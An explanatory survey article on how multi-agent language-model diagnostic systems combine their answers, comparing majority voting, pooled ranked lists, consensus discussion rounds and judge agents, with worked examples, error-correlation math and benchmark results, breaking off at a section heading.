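# Judge agents and majority consensus when AI diagnosticians disagree

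## How a panel of AI agents arrives at one diagnosis

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a description of a patient and name a likely disease. Some diagnostic systems give the same patient's description to several language models, or to one model several times with different instructions. Each model or run is called an agent. The agents often name different diseases but the user needs one answer, so the builders add an aggregation rule, which is a procedure for turning the agents' answers into one diagnosis. The rule may be to count votes, to have the agents discuss the case until they agree, or to have another model pick one of their answers. The choice of rule matters because the system can report a wrong diagnosis even when one of its agents named the right one.

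### Why builders use several agents

Panels of AI agents are usually inspired by the hospital case conference, such as the tumor board, where doctors from several specialties discuss a difficult case. In *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology*, Misaghi, Berkowitz and colleagues (2026) expected the benefit to come from disagreement, since models with different training can expose errors that one model would miss. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* that models from different companies are strong in different areas of medicine and that none is best in all of them. Combining answers can also help because a model's output varies from run to run, which is true outside medicine as well. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Consilium* that sampling several answers and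 combining them can improve results even if the agents don't communicate.

The best-known system of this type is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of physicians with distinct roles. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reported an average gain of 11 percentage points over the same models used alone. *Science* published a study of Microsoft's tool in October 2026, and the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO also estimates the cost of each test and pools answers across models, so the gain does not come from the panel format alone.

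The word "specialist" promises more than most systems deliver. A specialist agent is a language model, or one instance of it, with a prompt telling it to read the case from the viewpoint of one medical specialty. Bokov and colleagues observe that in most studies the specialization comes from that prompt, with no dedicated training and no outside check of competence. In Almasoud (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Rare Disease Diagnosis*, for instance, the pathologist, the internist and the radiologist are all GPT-5.1. Three votes from such a panel are probably closer to one opinion sampled three times than to the opinions of three doctors. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, audited six medical designs over 14,400 cases and found that agents failed to bring in the specialist knowledge of their role in 42.73%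 of them. (An automated auditor made that call, and it matched human experts less well here than on most other failures, so the figure is rough.)

Yuan and colleagues varied the models instead of the specialist roles, giving the same instructions to o4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-4.5-Sonnet, which come from three companies. On about 500 rare-disease cases, this mixed panel ranked the right disease first 39.31% of the time. The best single-model panel, made up of copies of Gemini, did so 36.63% of the time, slightly less often than Gemini alone, at 37.58%.

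### Producing, exchanging and choosing answers

A difference in performance between a panel and a single model can have several causes. The panel produces more answers, its agents have often read one another's text, and another model may make the final choice. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore separate three steps in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*.

1. Production: each agent reads the case independently and gives an answer with a rationale, meaning its written reasons. The answers and rationales together form the candidate pool.
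2. Exchange: the agents read one another's output and may repeat, reject, revise or combine what they find there. Some systems skip this step.
3. Choice: the aggregation rule turns whatever is now in the pool into one reported diagnosis.

If no agent has proposed the right diagnosis before the final choice, choosing among their answers cannot produce it. Discussion among the agents is less predictable because it can add the right diagnosis to their answers or remove it.

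An invented case, which later sections also use, illustrates how the rules differ. A patient has lost weight and has darkened skin, and blood tests show low sodium and high potassium. Of the five agents that read the case, three wrongly answer chronic gastroenteritis, a lasting inflammation of the stomach and gut. The other two correctly answer primary adrenal insufficiency, in which damaged adrenal glands make too little of the hormone aldosterone. Without enough of it, the kidneys lose sodium and retain potassium. The hormonal signal that drives the failing glands also darkens the skin. Gastroenteritis could explain the weight loss and perhaps the low sodium, but not the darkened skin, and diarrhea tends to lower potassium. This is a disputed case because the agents' first answers are not all the same. The two agents with the right answer are a correct minority, meaning that their answer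 is in the pool but has fewer votes than a wrong one.

A majority vote selects the most frequent answer, even if it has less than half of the votes. Here it selects chronic gastroenteritis by three votes to two. Some studies accept only a strict majority. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) applied this rule to a system that draws eight answers per question, and scored ties as errors.

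In a consensus round, the agents see one another's answers and may revise their own. The rounds repeat until the agents agree or reach a limit. The system in Wang and colleagues' study also retrieves medical documents on the disputed point between rounds, and stops at unanimity or after eight rounds. In the adrenal case, if the potassium result comes up and the three agents who chose gastroenteritis change their answers, the panel reports adrenal insufficiency. If the other two change theirs instead, it reports gastroenteritis with five votes out of five, and the final count doesn't show that the agents ever disagreed.

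A judge agent is a separate model call that reads the candidate answers and picks or writes the final one. It can side with the three agents in the majority or report adrenal insufficiency instead. A judge that writes its own answer can also name a disease that no agent proposed. The "chair" in Misaghi and colleagues' panels can do this because it composes a new answer after reading the case, four answers and four sets of peer reviews.

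Many systems combine these rules. Ji and colleagues tested an "open committee", in which five agents answer, revise once after reading each other's responses, and pass everything from both rounds to a judge. Their "evidence board" pools the agents' evidence but removes their identities, the vote counts and the links between evidence and answers before the judge reads it. They also tried weighting votes by a judge's ranking. Suppose the five answers in the adrenal case get weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, from best to worst. If the judge ranks the two right answers first and second, they win 9 to 6. If it ranks them first and fourth, they lose 7 to 8.

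In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026), each specialist votes to keep or refuse every candidate diagnosis, or abstains. If all the specialists who vote agree and they outnumber those who abstain, their verdict stands. If they agree but do not outnumber the abstainers, or if everyone abstains, the system uses the initial assessment of an "attending physician" agent. Arbitration occurs only when some specialists vote to keep a diagnosis and others vote to refuse it. The attending physician agent then rereads the case with the specialists' evidence and decides. The adrenal case would end in arbitration if the three gastroenteritis agents also voted to refuse adrenal insufficiency.

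### What a better rule can change

Whether a rule has any room to help depends on how often the agents disagree. Splitting the cases by the agents' first answers gives

accuracy = (share unanimous × accuracy when unanimous) + (share disputed × accuracy of the rule on disputed cases)

Suppose a panel of agents diagnoses 100 patients. The agents agree on 60 and are right on 54 of those (90%). In the 40 disputed cases, a majority vote gives the right diagnosis 20 times (50%), so overall accuracy is (54 + 20) / 100, or 74%. If a judge agent decides the disputed cases instead and is right on 24 of them (60%), overall accuracy rises to (54 + 24) / 100, or 78%. A ten-point improvement on the disputed cases therefore raises overall accuracy by four points.

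The unanimous cases still contribute 0.54, because a rule that only picks among the agents' answers cannot change the result when they all agree. The six other cases in that group are unanimous errors, in which all the agents give the same wrong answer. Correcting them requires something that can bring in a new answer, such as fresh evidence, a different model or a judge free to write its own diagnosis. Unanimous errors are not rare. In Wang and colleagues' main test, the agents agreed unanimously on 59% of questions in the first round, and 13.4% of those answers were wrong.

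The oracle ceiling is the highest accuracy a system could reach by picking among the agents' answers. It assumes the system chooses the right answer whenever any agent has given it. If at least one agent gives the right answer in 32 of the 40 disputed cases, the ceiling is 54 + 32 = 86%. The other 14 points are the six unanimous errors and the eight disputed cases in which every agent was wrong. Real systems can fall well short of the ceiling, by 13 to 14 points in Ji and colleagues' medical tests.

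No working rule can close that whole gap, because it would have to know the answer already. Lucky guesses also raise the ceiling on multiple-choice questions. If five agents guess at random among four options, at least one will pick the right answer 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵), or 41% of the time with ten options. Some of the right answers in a pool are therefore guesses with no good reasoning behind them, which leaves a judge little basis for recognising them.

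### Scoring a diagnosis

Multiple choice is the simplest scoring method, in which the system earns a point if its option matches the answer key. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, noticed models losing points for right answers in an unexpected format, and wrote a grading function that accepts the letter, the text of the option or both. Matching the key also doesn't test the rationale, which may contain errors even when the letter is right.

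When the system writes a diagnosis in its own words, the strictest common score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which its first diagnosis is correct. Top-5 accuracy counts a case as correct if the right diagnosis is among its first five. On a set of 165 complex case reports, Yuan and colleagues' mixed panel scored 36.36% on top-1 accuracy and 49.09% on top-5. Free text also needs a grader that can recognise synonyms, and researchers now mostly use another language model for this. *DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (2026) used two, which agreed on 86–87% of answers, so the result for roughly one answer in seven depended on the grader. Yuan and colleagues found that their grading model marked down diagnoses for being more specific than the reference, such as "Sjögren's syndrome with lymphomatous transformation" when the reference was only "Sjögren syndrome". A physician then reviewed the 88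 cases in that part of the test.

Almasoud's grading model gives partial credit, with 10 points for an exact match or synonym, 5 for a close relative (such as "muscular dystrophy" when the correct diagnosis is Duchenne muscular dystrophy) and 0 for a miss. A score of 50% could therefore mean that half of the diagnoses were exact, or that all of them were merely close. Almasoud also reports "reasoning recall", the share of cases in which the agents name the correct disease anywhere in their exchange. This resembles the oracle ceiling, but it counts passing mentions and gives no credit for close relatives, so the difference between recall and accuracy mixes two scales.

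The literature uses "LLM-as-a-judge" for both judge agents and models that grade a panel's answers. A judge agent is part of the diagnostic system and has to choose a diagnosis without knowing the correct one. A grader works afterwards, with access to the reference diagnosis, and has no influence on what the panel reports. Almasoud's debate design uses GPT-5.1 for both roles, with one call to settle the debate and another to grade the result. Misaghi and colleagues separated the roles further by grading with models that were not on any panel.

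Four sources of test cases come up repeatedly in this field:

- MedQA is a set of 12,723 English questions from US medical licensing exams and mock tests, with four options each and 1,273 questions held out for testing. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, included questions on treatment and disease mechanisms as well as diagnosis.
- MedXpertQA has 4,460 exam questions across 17 specialties, of which 2,450 are text-only test questions with ten options. Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *MedXpertQA*, threw out any question that one of their basic models answered correctly in all four attempts, which removes many of the cases on which a panel would agree and be right.
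- MIMIC-IV is a database of real, de-identified patient records from a Boston hospital, covering 2008 to 2019. Its coded diagnoses come from billing, and Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, warn against treating their order as a ranking of importance.
- The 302 rare-disease cases, which Almasoud took from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, come from published clinical reports in 33 disease categories and present each patient as at a first consultation.

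Scores from different tests cannot be compared. Warner and colleagues ran dozens of models on both exam sets, and the average was 0.784 on MedQA and about 0.24 on MedXpertQA. Random guessing scores 25% with four options and 10% with ten. Tests based on MIMIC-IV also differ, because it is a database from which each team builds its own test. Lu and colleagues ask for every correct diagnosis from a list that also contains wrong ones, while *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) scores a single final diagnosis. Even within Lu and colleagues' test, the same output from their system running on one model scores 87.50 on F1, which gives credit for partly correct lists, and 67.10 when only a perfect list counts.

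## Majority voting and pooled ranked lists

To take a majority vote, a program works out which of the agents' independent answers name the same disease, then counts the votes for each disease. The count ignores the rationales, so a well-argued answer counts the same as a guess. Voting is attractive because it takes little computation and because, under strict conditions, a group of mediocre voters is more accurate than any of its members. Panels of language models often fail to meet those conditions.

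### Matching, counting and ties

On multiple-choice questions, the agents answer with a letter, so their answers can be compared directly. For free-text diagnoses, the usual method is to convert each one to a code from a standard medical vocabulary. In *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics*, Kurvers, Nuzzolese and colleagues (2023) used SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a number and a list of synonyms. Their program tidies the text, for example by turning plurals into singulars, and then looks for an entry with exactly the same words. "OSA" and "obstructive sleep apnea" get the same code and count as one diagnosis. "Sleep apnea" has a different code, so a vote for it does not count toward the obstructive form, even though a doctor might say the two answers agree.

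Exact matching leaves some answers without a code, and Kurvers and colleagues had to discard 13.1% of their diagnoses for this reason. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues used a similar procedure, which matched 84% of physicians' answers but only 78% of language models' answers. For the rest, they used a model trained on medical text to turn each answer and each SNOMED CT entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and took the closest entry. On answers that exact matching had already handled, this second method chose the same code 99.4% of the time. The leftover answers are presumably harder, though, and the method always assigns a code, even if no entry fits well. In *H-DDx* (2025), a search instead returns 15 candidate names from the ICD disease classification, and GPT-4o has to pick one.

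Matching also has to treat right and wrong answers alike. Kurvers and colleagues criticise an earlier study by Barnett and colleagues (2019) for merging the synonyms of the correct diagnosis but not those of the wrong ones. This splits the votes for a wrong disease among its names, which makes the group look more accurate than it is. The method also cannot work in a clinic, where nobody knows the correct diagnosis yet.

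Majority voting needs a rule for ties. An odd number of agents prevents ties only when there are two possible answers, since five agents can also split two, two and one. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, break a tie by choosing the answer of the most accurate model among those tied. Kurvers and colleagues choose a code for a disorder over a code for a finding, and otherwise choose at random. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, count ties as errors, and in one of their tests a panel with ten votes tied on 13% of the items. With that many ties, the choice of rule alone can shift the reported accuracy by several points.

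### The jury calculation

The mathematical case for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a case has two possible answers and that five voters are each right with probability p. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so that one voter's mistake says nothing about whether the others are wrong too. The majority is right if at least three voters are right. There are ten ways to choose which three of the five are right, five ways to choose which four, and one way for all five, so

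P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68.3%. Five voters who are each right 60% of the time gain about eight percentage points by voting. At 70% each, the majority is right 83.7% of the time. At 40% each, it is right 31.7% of the time, which is worse than a single voter. Adding voters strengthens the effect in both directions. With 25 voters, the majority is right 84.6% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, and 15.4% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

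### Wrong answers that scatter or cluster

A diagnostic question usually has far more than two possible answers, so an answer can win with less than half of the votes. In the adrenal case, the right answer loses by three votes to two because all three wrong votes go to the same disease. If those three agents had instead answered chronic gastroenteritis, celiac disease and anorexia nervosa, the right answer would have won with two votes out of five. The agents are equally accurate in both versions, but the result depends on whether the wrong votes go to one disease or several.

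*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives the general rule that when one model answers the same case many times, the vote settles on the model's most frequent answer. If a model names the right disease only 30% of the time but spreads its other answers evenly over ten wrong ones, a large vote will nearly always be right. But a large vote will nearly always be wrong if the model names the right disease 45% of the time and a single wrong one the other 55%.

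Their experiments used 13 fairly small models on mathematics, science and general knowledge. On school mathematics problems, a vote of five agents scored 34.1%, no better than the 34.3% for a single agent, although at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the problems. The scores are low partly because most of the models had to answer before writing out any reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions encourage wrong answers to cluster, because there are few wrong options and exam writers try to make them tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Medical exams can produce the same pattern. *Unanimously Wrong* reports that on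 MedXpertQA all eight first-round answers agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79.0% of these unanimous answers were wrong.

Free text allows wrong answers to vary more, since SNOMED CT lists more than 83,000 disorders. Barabucci, Shia and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy*, attribute the success of their pooled diagnoses to the tendency of several models to share a good answer, while a bad one tends to come from a single model. The two accounts are compatible if the answer format matters as much as it seems to. In that case, results from exam questions may understate how well voting can work for open diagnoses.

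### Voters that share mistakes

The jury calculation assumes independent mistakes, but language models' mistakes are not independent, if only because some cases are harder than others for all of them. For example, an invented model that chooses between two answers might be right 90% of the time on half of the cases and 30% of the time on the other half. It averages 60%, so the jury calculation predicts that a vote of five runs will be right 68.3% of the time. But the vote is right on 99.1% of the easy cases and 16.3% of the hard ones, an average of 57.7%, which is slightly worse than a single run. Adding runs moves the average toward 50%, because the vote becomes right on nearly every easy case and wrong on nearly every hard one.

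The usual measure of this overlap is the error correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if two voters' mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. A short derivation in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows what it does to a vote. With n voters who are each right with probability p, the share of right votes has the variance

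p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Independent voters would have a variance of p(1 − p) divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent voters whose vote share would be just as noisy:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the invented model, ρ is 0.375, so five runs are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.375) = 2 independent voters. Adding more runs cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 2.7.

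Hossain and colleagues applied the formula to a panel of ten judges, using five small models with two prompt styles each. The judges' errors had a mean correlation of 0.21. The effective number was therefore 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5 independent voters, and adding more similar judges could not raise it above about 4.8. These judges chose the better of two pieces of text rather than diagnosing patients, so a diagnostic panel may well have a different correlation.

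Hossain and colleagues warn that the effective number also doesn't predict how often the majority is right. Including weaker models can make a panel more independent but less accurate. In their tests, three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) had errors with a correlation of 0.56. The three counted as only 1.4 independent voters, yet their majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 strong and weak models counted as 3.8 voters but was right 91.5% of the time. On a second set of comparisons, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

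Giving agents different prompts seems to be a poor way to make their errors more independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the errors of two voters were as strongly correlated when their prompt styles differed as when they matched. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similar result in competition mathematics, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.6 independent votes. Assigning each attempt a different problem-solving strategy did not fix this. Neither experiment used medical roles, but specialist agents also usually differ only in their prompts.

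Using models from different companies is more promising, though the evidence conflicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, leading models from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. Both studies found greater overlap among more accurate models. If that holds for diagnosis, voting may help less as models improve.

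Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how much error remains with an unlimited number of models. They assume true-or-false questions and models that are all equally accurate. Whether a model errs depends on a hidden score, part of which all the models share and part of which is its own. Even the best possible rule for combining their answers then has an error rate of at least

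Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where α is each model's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores (a different quantity from the error correlation above). With models that are 80% accurate and a hidden correlation of 0.5, the error rate never falls below about 12%. Turkmen and colleagues also prove that picking the most accurate models is optimal if errors are independent. If errors overlap, a weaker model with different blind spots can be the better addition. They illustrate this with a medical exam question on which a group made up mostly of GPT models was wrong, while a less accurate group from four companies was right.

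People share mistakes too. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, participants without AI help were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%. The jury calculation gives 75.6% if errors are independent, so voting produced about a third of the expected gain.

### Votes compared with the best single model

A vote nearly always beats the average member of a panel, but when the members differ widely, it is more useful to compare the vote with the best member, which a builder could use alone. Nananukul and Kejriwal made this comparison with current models on 3,076 medical questions, many of them exam questions on single facts rather than patient cases. A majority vote of twelve models scored 88.0%, and the best single model scored 88.3%. The best committee of four reached 89.4%, but the researchers found it by trying every combination on the same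 questions, so 89.4% is the most a builder could get by choosing a committee in advance. Half of the twelve models were their developers' smaller ones, and all votes counted equally.

Smaller models gave a slightly better result in *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026). On three sets of medical questions, the best combination averaged 78.9% and the best single model 77.7%. Other combinations fell as low as 72.2%, so the gain depended on knowing which models to include. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixed teams outperformed their average member but not their strongest one on questions with a single right answer.

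### Pooling ranked lists

A vote uses only each agent's first answer. Doctors often write a differential diagnosis, a list of possible diseases with the most likely first, and language models can do the same. Pooling combines these lists, so a disease can gain support from agents that ranked it second or third. The most common method gives each diagnosis a score of 1/rank on each list (1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third) and 0 if it is absent. A program converts the diagnoses to standard codes, adds up the scores for each code and ranks the diagnoses by total.

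Suppose three agents each list three diagnoses for the adrenal patient, and the second agent calls primary adrenal insufficiency "Addison's disease."

| Diagnosis | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary adrenal insufficiency | 2nd: 0.50 | 1st: 1.00 | 2nd: 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Chronic gastroenteritis | 1st: 1.00 | 3rd: 0.33 | 3rd: 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Celiac disease | 3rd: 0.33 | – | 1st: 1.00 | 1.33 |
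| Anorexia nervosa | – | 2nd: 0.50 | – | 0.50 |

A vote on the first answers would end in a three-way tie. Pooling puts adrenal insufficiency first because every agent ranked it first or second. If the program's matching step failed to recognise "Addison's disease" as a synonym, the right diagnosis would split into two entries with 1.00 point each, and chronic gastroenteritis would rank first with 1.67.

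The 1/rank formula is a convention, and others are possible. Kurvers and colleagues compared it with 1/rank², which favors first places more strongly, and with equal points for every diagnosis on a list. Equal points generally did worst, while the other two performed about equally well. In the example, equal points would leave adrenal insufficiency and gastroenteritis tied at three points each. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) uses 1/(κ + rank), where a larger constant κ makes the scores more even. With κ = 9, the first three places earn 1/10, 1/11 and 1/12. That system merges a language model's list with one from a program that matches symptoms against a database of diseases. The program supplies numerical scores and the language model supplies only an order, so the two lists have only ranks in common.

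Researchers first used these methods to pool the opinions of people. Kurvers and colleagues took 1,333 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students solve teaching cases, and combined the answers of ten people per case. The right diagnosis was among the top three 46% of the time for one person and 76% for a group of ten.

Barabucci and colleagues then pooled four language models on 200 cases from the same platform and reached a top-five accuracy of 78.0%. Single models averaged 59.0%, but GPT-4 alone reached 72.0%, so the gain over the best model was six percentage points, or 12 cases. One group of three models did slightly better than all four, at 79.0%. The study reused Barnett and colleagues' synonym matching, which may have favored the correct diagnoses.

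### Pooling models with physicians

Zöller and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2025, using 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project and 40,762 differential diagnoses by physicians. They had five language models list their five most likely diagnoses for each case, then pooled the lists, weighting each diagnosis by 1/rank. They also weighted each model by its performance on a fifth of the cases and tested the result on the rest. A model gained more weight for being right when more of the others were wrong. If answers were scored only as right or wrong, a model gained 0.8 when it alone was right and nothing when all five were right. The physicians shared a single weight because many of them had diagnosed only a few cases.

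The preprint, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2024), *Human-AI collectives produce the most accurate differential diagnoses*, gives the figures for each model.

| | Right diagnosis first | Right diagnosis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 48.7% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4 | 44.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 40.8% | 55.4% |
| Mistral Large | 38.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 23.1% | 44.8% |
| All five pooled | 48.2% | 71.8% |

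Pooling raised top-five accuracy by almost seven points over the best single model but did not improve the accuracy of the first answer. There, the five models together only about matched Claude 3 Opus alone, and no other combination exceeded 48.8%. This is probably because one model can be enough to bring a missing disease into the top five, but a disease ranks first only if it outscores the wrong answers that several models share. A pooled list is therefore more useful to a doctor deciding what to consider than to a system that must report one diagnosis.

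Adding physicians helped more. A single physician's list improved the results of every model, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician and the pool of all five outperformed 85% of physicians on the cases that each had solved. The models' lists missed the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician had listed it in 30% to 38% of those cases, most often in first place, and pools of five physicians had listed it in 55% to 65%. When a pool of five physicians missed the right diagnosis, a model's list contained it in only 17% to 32% of cases.

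Zöller and colleagues attribute the benefit to physicians and models making different errors. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong first diagnosis more often than a model and a physician did. In mixed groups, wrong answers were therefore less likely to match, while correct ones still matched and rose to the top of the pooled list. Replacing one member of a physician group with either of the two best models also improved the group's accuracy, although part of that gain must come from those models being better than the average physician.

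The cases came from a teaching platform whose editors may leave out very common and very difficult ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the gains they found as an upper bound for clinical practice. The weights also require a record of past accuracy, which a new system would not have, but pooling with equal weights still generally beat individual models and physicians. The five models date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, so adding a physician may help less today.

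## Discussion rounds that end in consensus

A vote or a pooled list uses the agents' answers as they are. In a discussion, the majority and the outvoted agents can each persuade the other side. Discussion therefore improves on a vote only if it corrects wrong majorities more often than it overturns right ones.

### The consensus loop

A typical system runs through five steps:

1. Each agent reads the case and gives an answer with a rationale.
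2. The system shows each agent some or all of the other agents' answers and rationales.
3. Each agent answers again, and may keep or change its diagnosis.
4. The system tests whether enough agents now agree.
5. If they do, or if the discussion has reached its limit, the system reports a diagnosis. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

Many systems also run the test right after step 1, so cases where the agents agree from the start skip the discussion. The "Council of AIs" in *Collaborative intelligence in AI* (Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) works this way. Five copies of GPT-4 answer an exam question, and a "facilitator", which also uses GPT-4, checks whether their answers match. If they don't, the facilitator summarises the positions, writes a question about the point in dispute and asks all five copies to answer the exam question again. This repeats until they agree.

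Systems differ in which agents read each other's messages. Ji and colleagues ran the loop with five agents in four layouts. In the complete layout, every agent reads every message. In the star, the outer agents communicate only through a central one. In the ring, each agent reads only its two neighbors' messages, and in the hierarchy, agents report upward through intermediaries. Accuracy was similar in all four layouts.

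The order of speaking may matter more. If the agents speak in turn, the second agent reads the first one's answer before giving its own, so the panel never collects independent answers. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) noticed that later agents tended to polish the first agent's answer instead of proposing another. Making every agent write its own answer before reading anyone else's raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points on StrategyQA, a set of general questions that take several steps of reasoning. A stricter version, in which agents never exchange messages and see only one another's solutions from the previous round, raised it by 7.4 points.

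### When the discussion stops

Kaesberg and colleagues compared three thresholds for agreement: more than half of the agents, more than 66% of them, and all of them. With five agents, these require three, four and five matching answers. In the adrenal case, the first answers favor chronic gastroenteritis three to two, which already meets the lowest threshold. A system that checks for agreement before any discussion would stop there and report that diagnosis, as a vote would. The other two thresholds require at least one round of discussion.

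Their panels had only three agents, though, and two out of three is 66.7%, so the two lower thresholds require nearly the same level of agreement. Requiring unanimity made little difference either. On each of the study's six tests, the scores under the three thresholds were within 3.5 points of one another. The agents generally agreed after an average of only 1.42 rounds, which left little disagreement for a stricter rule to resolve.

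Other systems leave the decision to a model. In the Multi-Agent Conversation system, which Yuan and colleagues adapted for their comparison of companies, three "doctor" agents speak in a fixed order and end every message with a ranked list of diagnoses. A supervisor agent comments on the lists and decides when to stop, with a limit of 13 turns. Its instructions are to stop only when all the doctors fully agree, but no program counts their answers, and the supervisor writes the final list itself. The supervisor therefore does part of a judge agent's work, and a good result may be due as much to it as to the discussion.

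In Ji and colleagues' layout test, the discussion ended if all five agents agreed, or if the leading answer had enough support after the program weighted each vote by the agent's stated confidence. Under this rule, 90% to 95% of runs stopped after one round.

Some discussions never reach agreement. Kaesberg and colleagues also tested approval voting, in which each agent may vote for as many answers as it likes. The agents often voted for all of them, and 59% of these discussions ended without a decision.

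### Consensus or a vote after talking

*Voting or Consensus?* is the usual reference for the claim that the best decision rule depends on the task. Its experiment changed only that rule. Under the voting rules, the agents discussed the question for three rounds before voting, so the study compared two ways to end a discussion, not discussion with independent voting. All the agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. The table gives the average score for each family of rules, excluding approval voting, and the score of a single copy of the model told to reason step by step.

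| Test | One model | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (multistep reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues conclude that consensus works better for knowledge tasks, by an average of 2.8 points, and voting for reasoning tasks, by 13.2 points. They suggest that repeated checking catches factual errors, while voting keeps several lines of reasoning open for longer.

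The averages are not very reliable. The advantage of consensus on the knowledge tests is about as large as the variation between runs. On the reasoning tests, one set shows no difference, and two-thirds of the total gap comes from MuSR. The small model had trouble following the MuSR prompt, both alone and under the consensus rules, and the large gap did not appear with the 70B version of Llama 3. With that larger model, discussion outperformed a single copy of the model reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

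None of the six sets tests diagnosis, which needs both knowledge and reasoning, so the study offers little guidance on which rule a diagnostic panel should use. Its results on longer discussions are probably more relevant. On StrategyQA, accuracy fell slightly as the number of rounds before the vote increased from one to ten, and rose slightly with more agents. Agents were also less likely to challenge a panel's final answer if they could read the discussion that led to it.

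### Evidence in favor of discussion

The Council of AIs provides the clearest case for discussion because its first-round votes were recorded. Shaikh and colleagues gave it 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing exams. A vote on the first answers was correct for 91.7% of the questions, and the final consensus was correct for 94.7%.

Sixty-five questions started with a split panel:

| | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion |
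|---|---|---|
| First-round majority right | 44 | 2 |
| First-round majority wrong | 10 | 9 |

Discussion corrected 10 of 19 wrong majorities and overturned 2 of 46 right ones. In three of the 19 cases, no agent had proposed the right answer, and the agents didn't find it through discussion. They reached the right answer in 10 of the 16 cases where at least one of them had proposed it.

The result depends on only 12 questions that changed between correct and incorrect. The odds ratio of 5.0 in favor of correction has a 95% confidence interval from 1.1 to 22.8, and the difference would no longer be statistically significant if the split had been nine to three instead of ten to two. The reported counts are also slightly inconsistent. Shaikh and colleagues mention only one correct majority that became wrong, and the overall totals imply a net gain of ten questions instead of eight.

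The study also used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long out of date. Only about a third of the questions that the facilitator sent to discussion asked for a diagnosis, and the rest covered topics such as disease mechanisms and the next step in care. The study did not test whether a larger vote would have gained as much for the same computation.

The original Multi-Agent Conversation study, *Enhancing diagnostic capability with multi-agents conversational large language models* (2025), did compare discussion with repeated sampling. It tested four doctor agents and a supervisor, all running on GPT-4, on the 302 rare-disease cases that Almasoud later reused. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, the panel's most likely diagnosis was right in 34.11% of cases at the first consultation, compared with 19.65% for GPT-4 alone. The panel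 also did better than self-consistency, a method that samples one model several times and takes the most common answer. However, the panel produced more text than self-consistency, so the comparison was uneven.

### Teams from one company and from several

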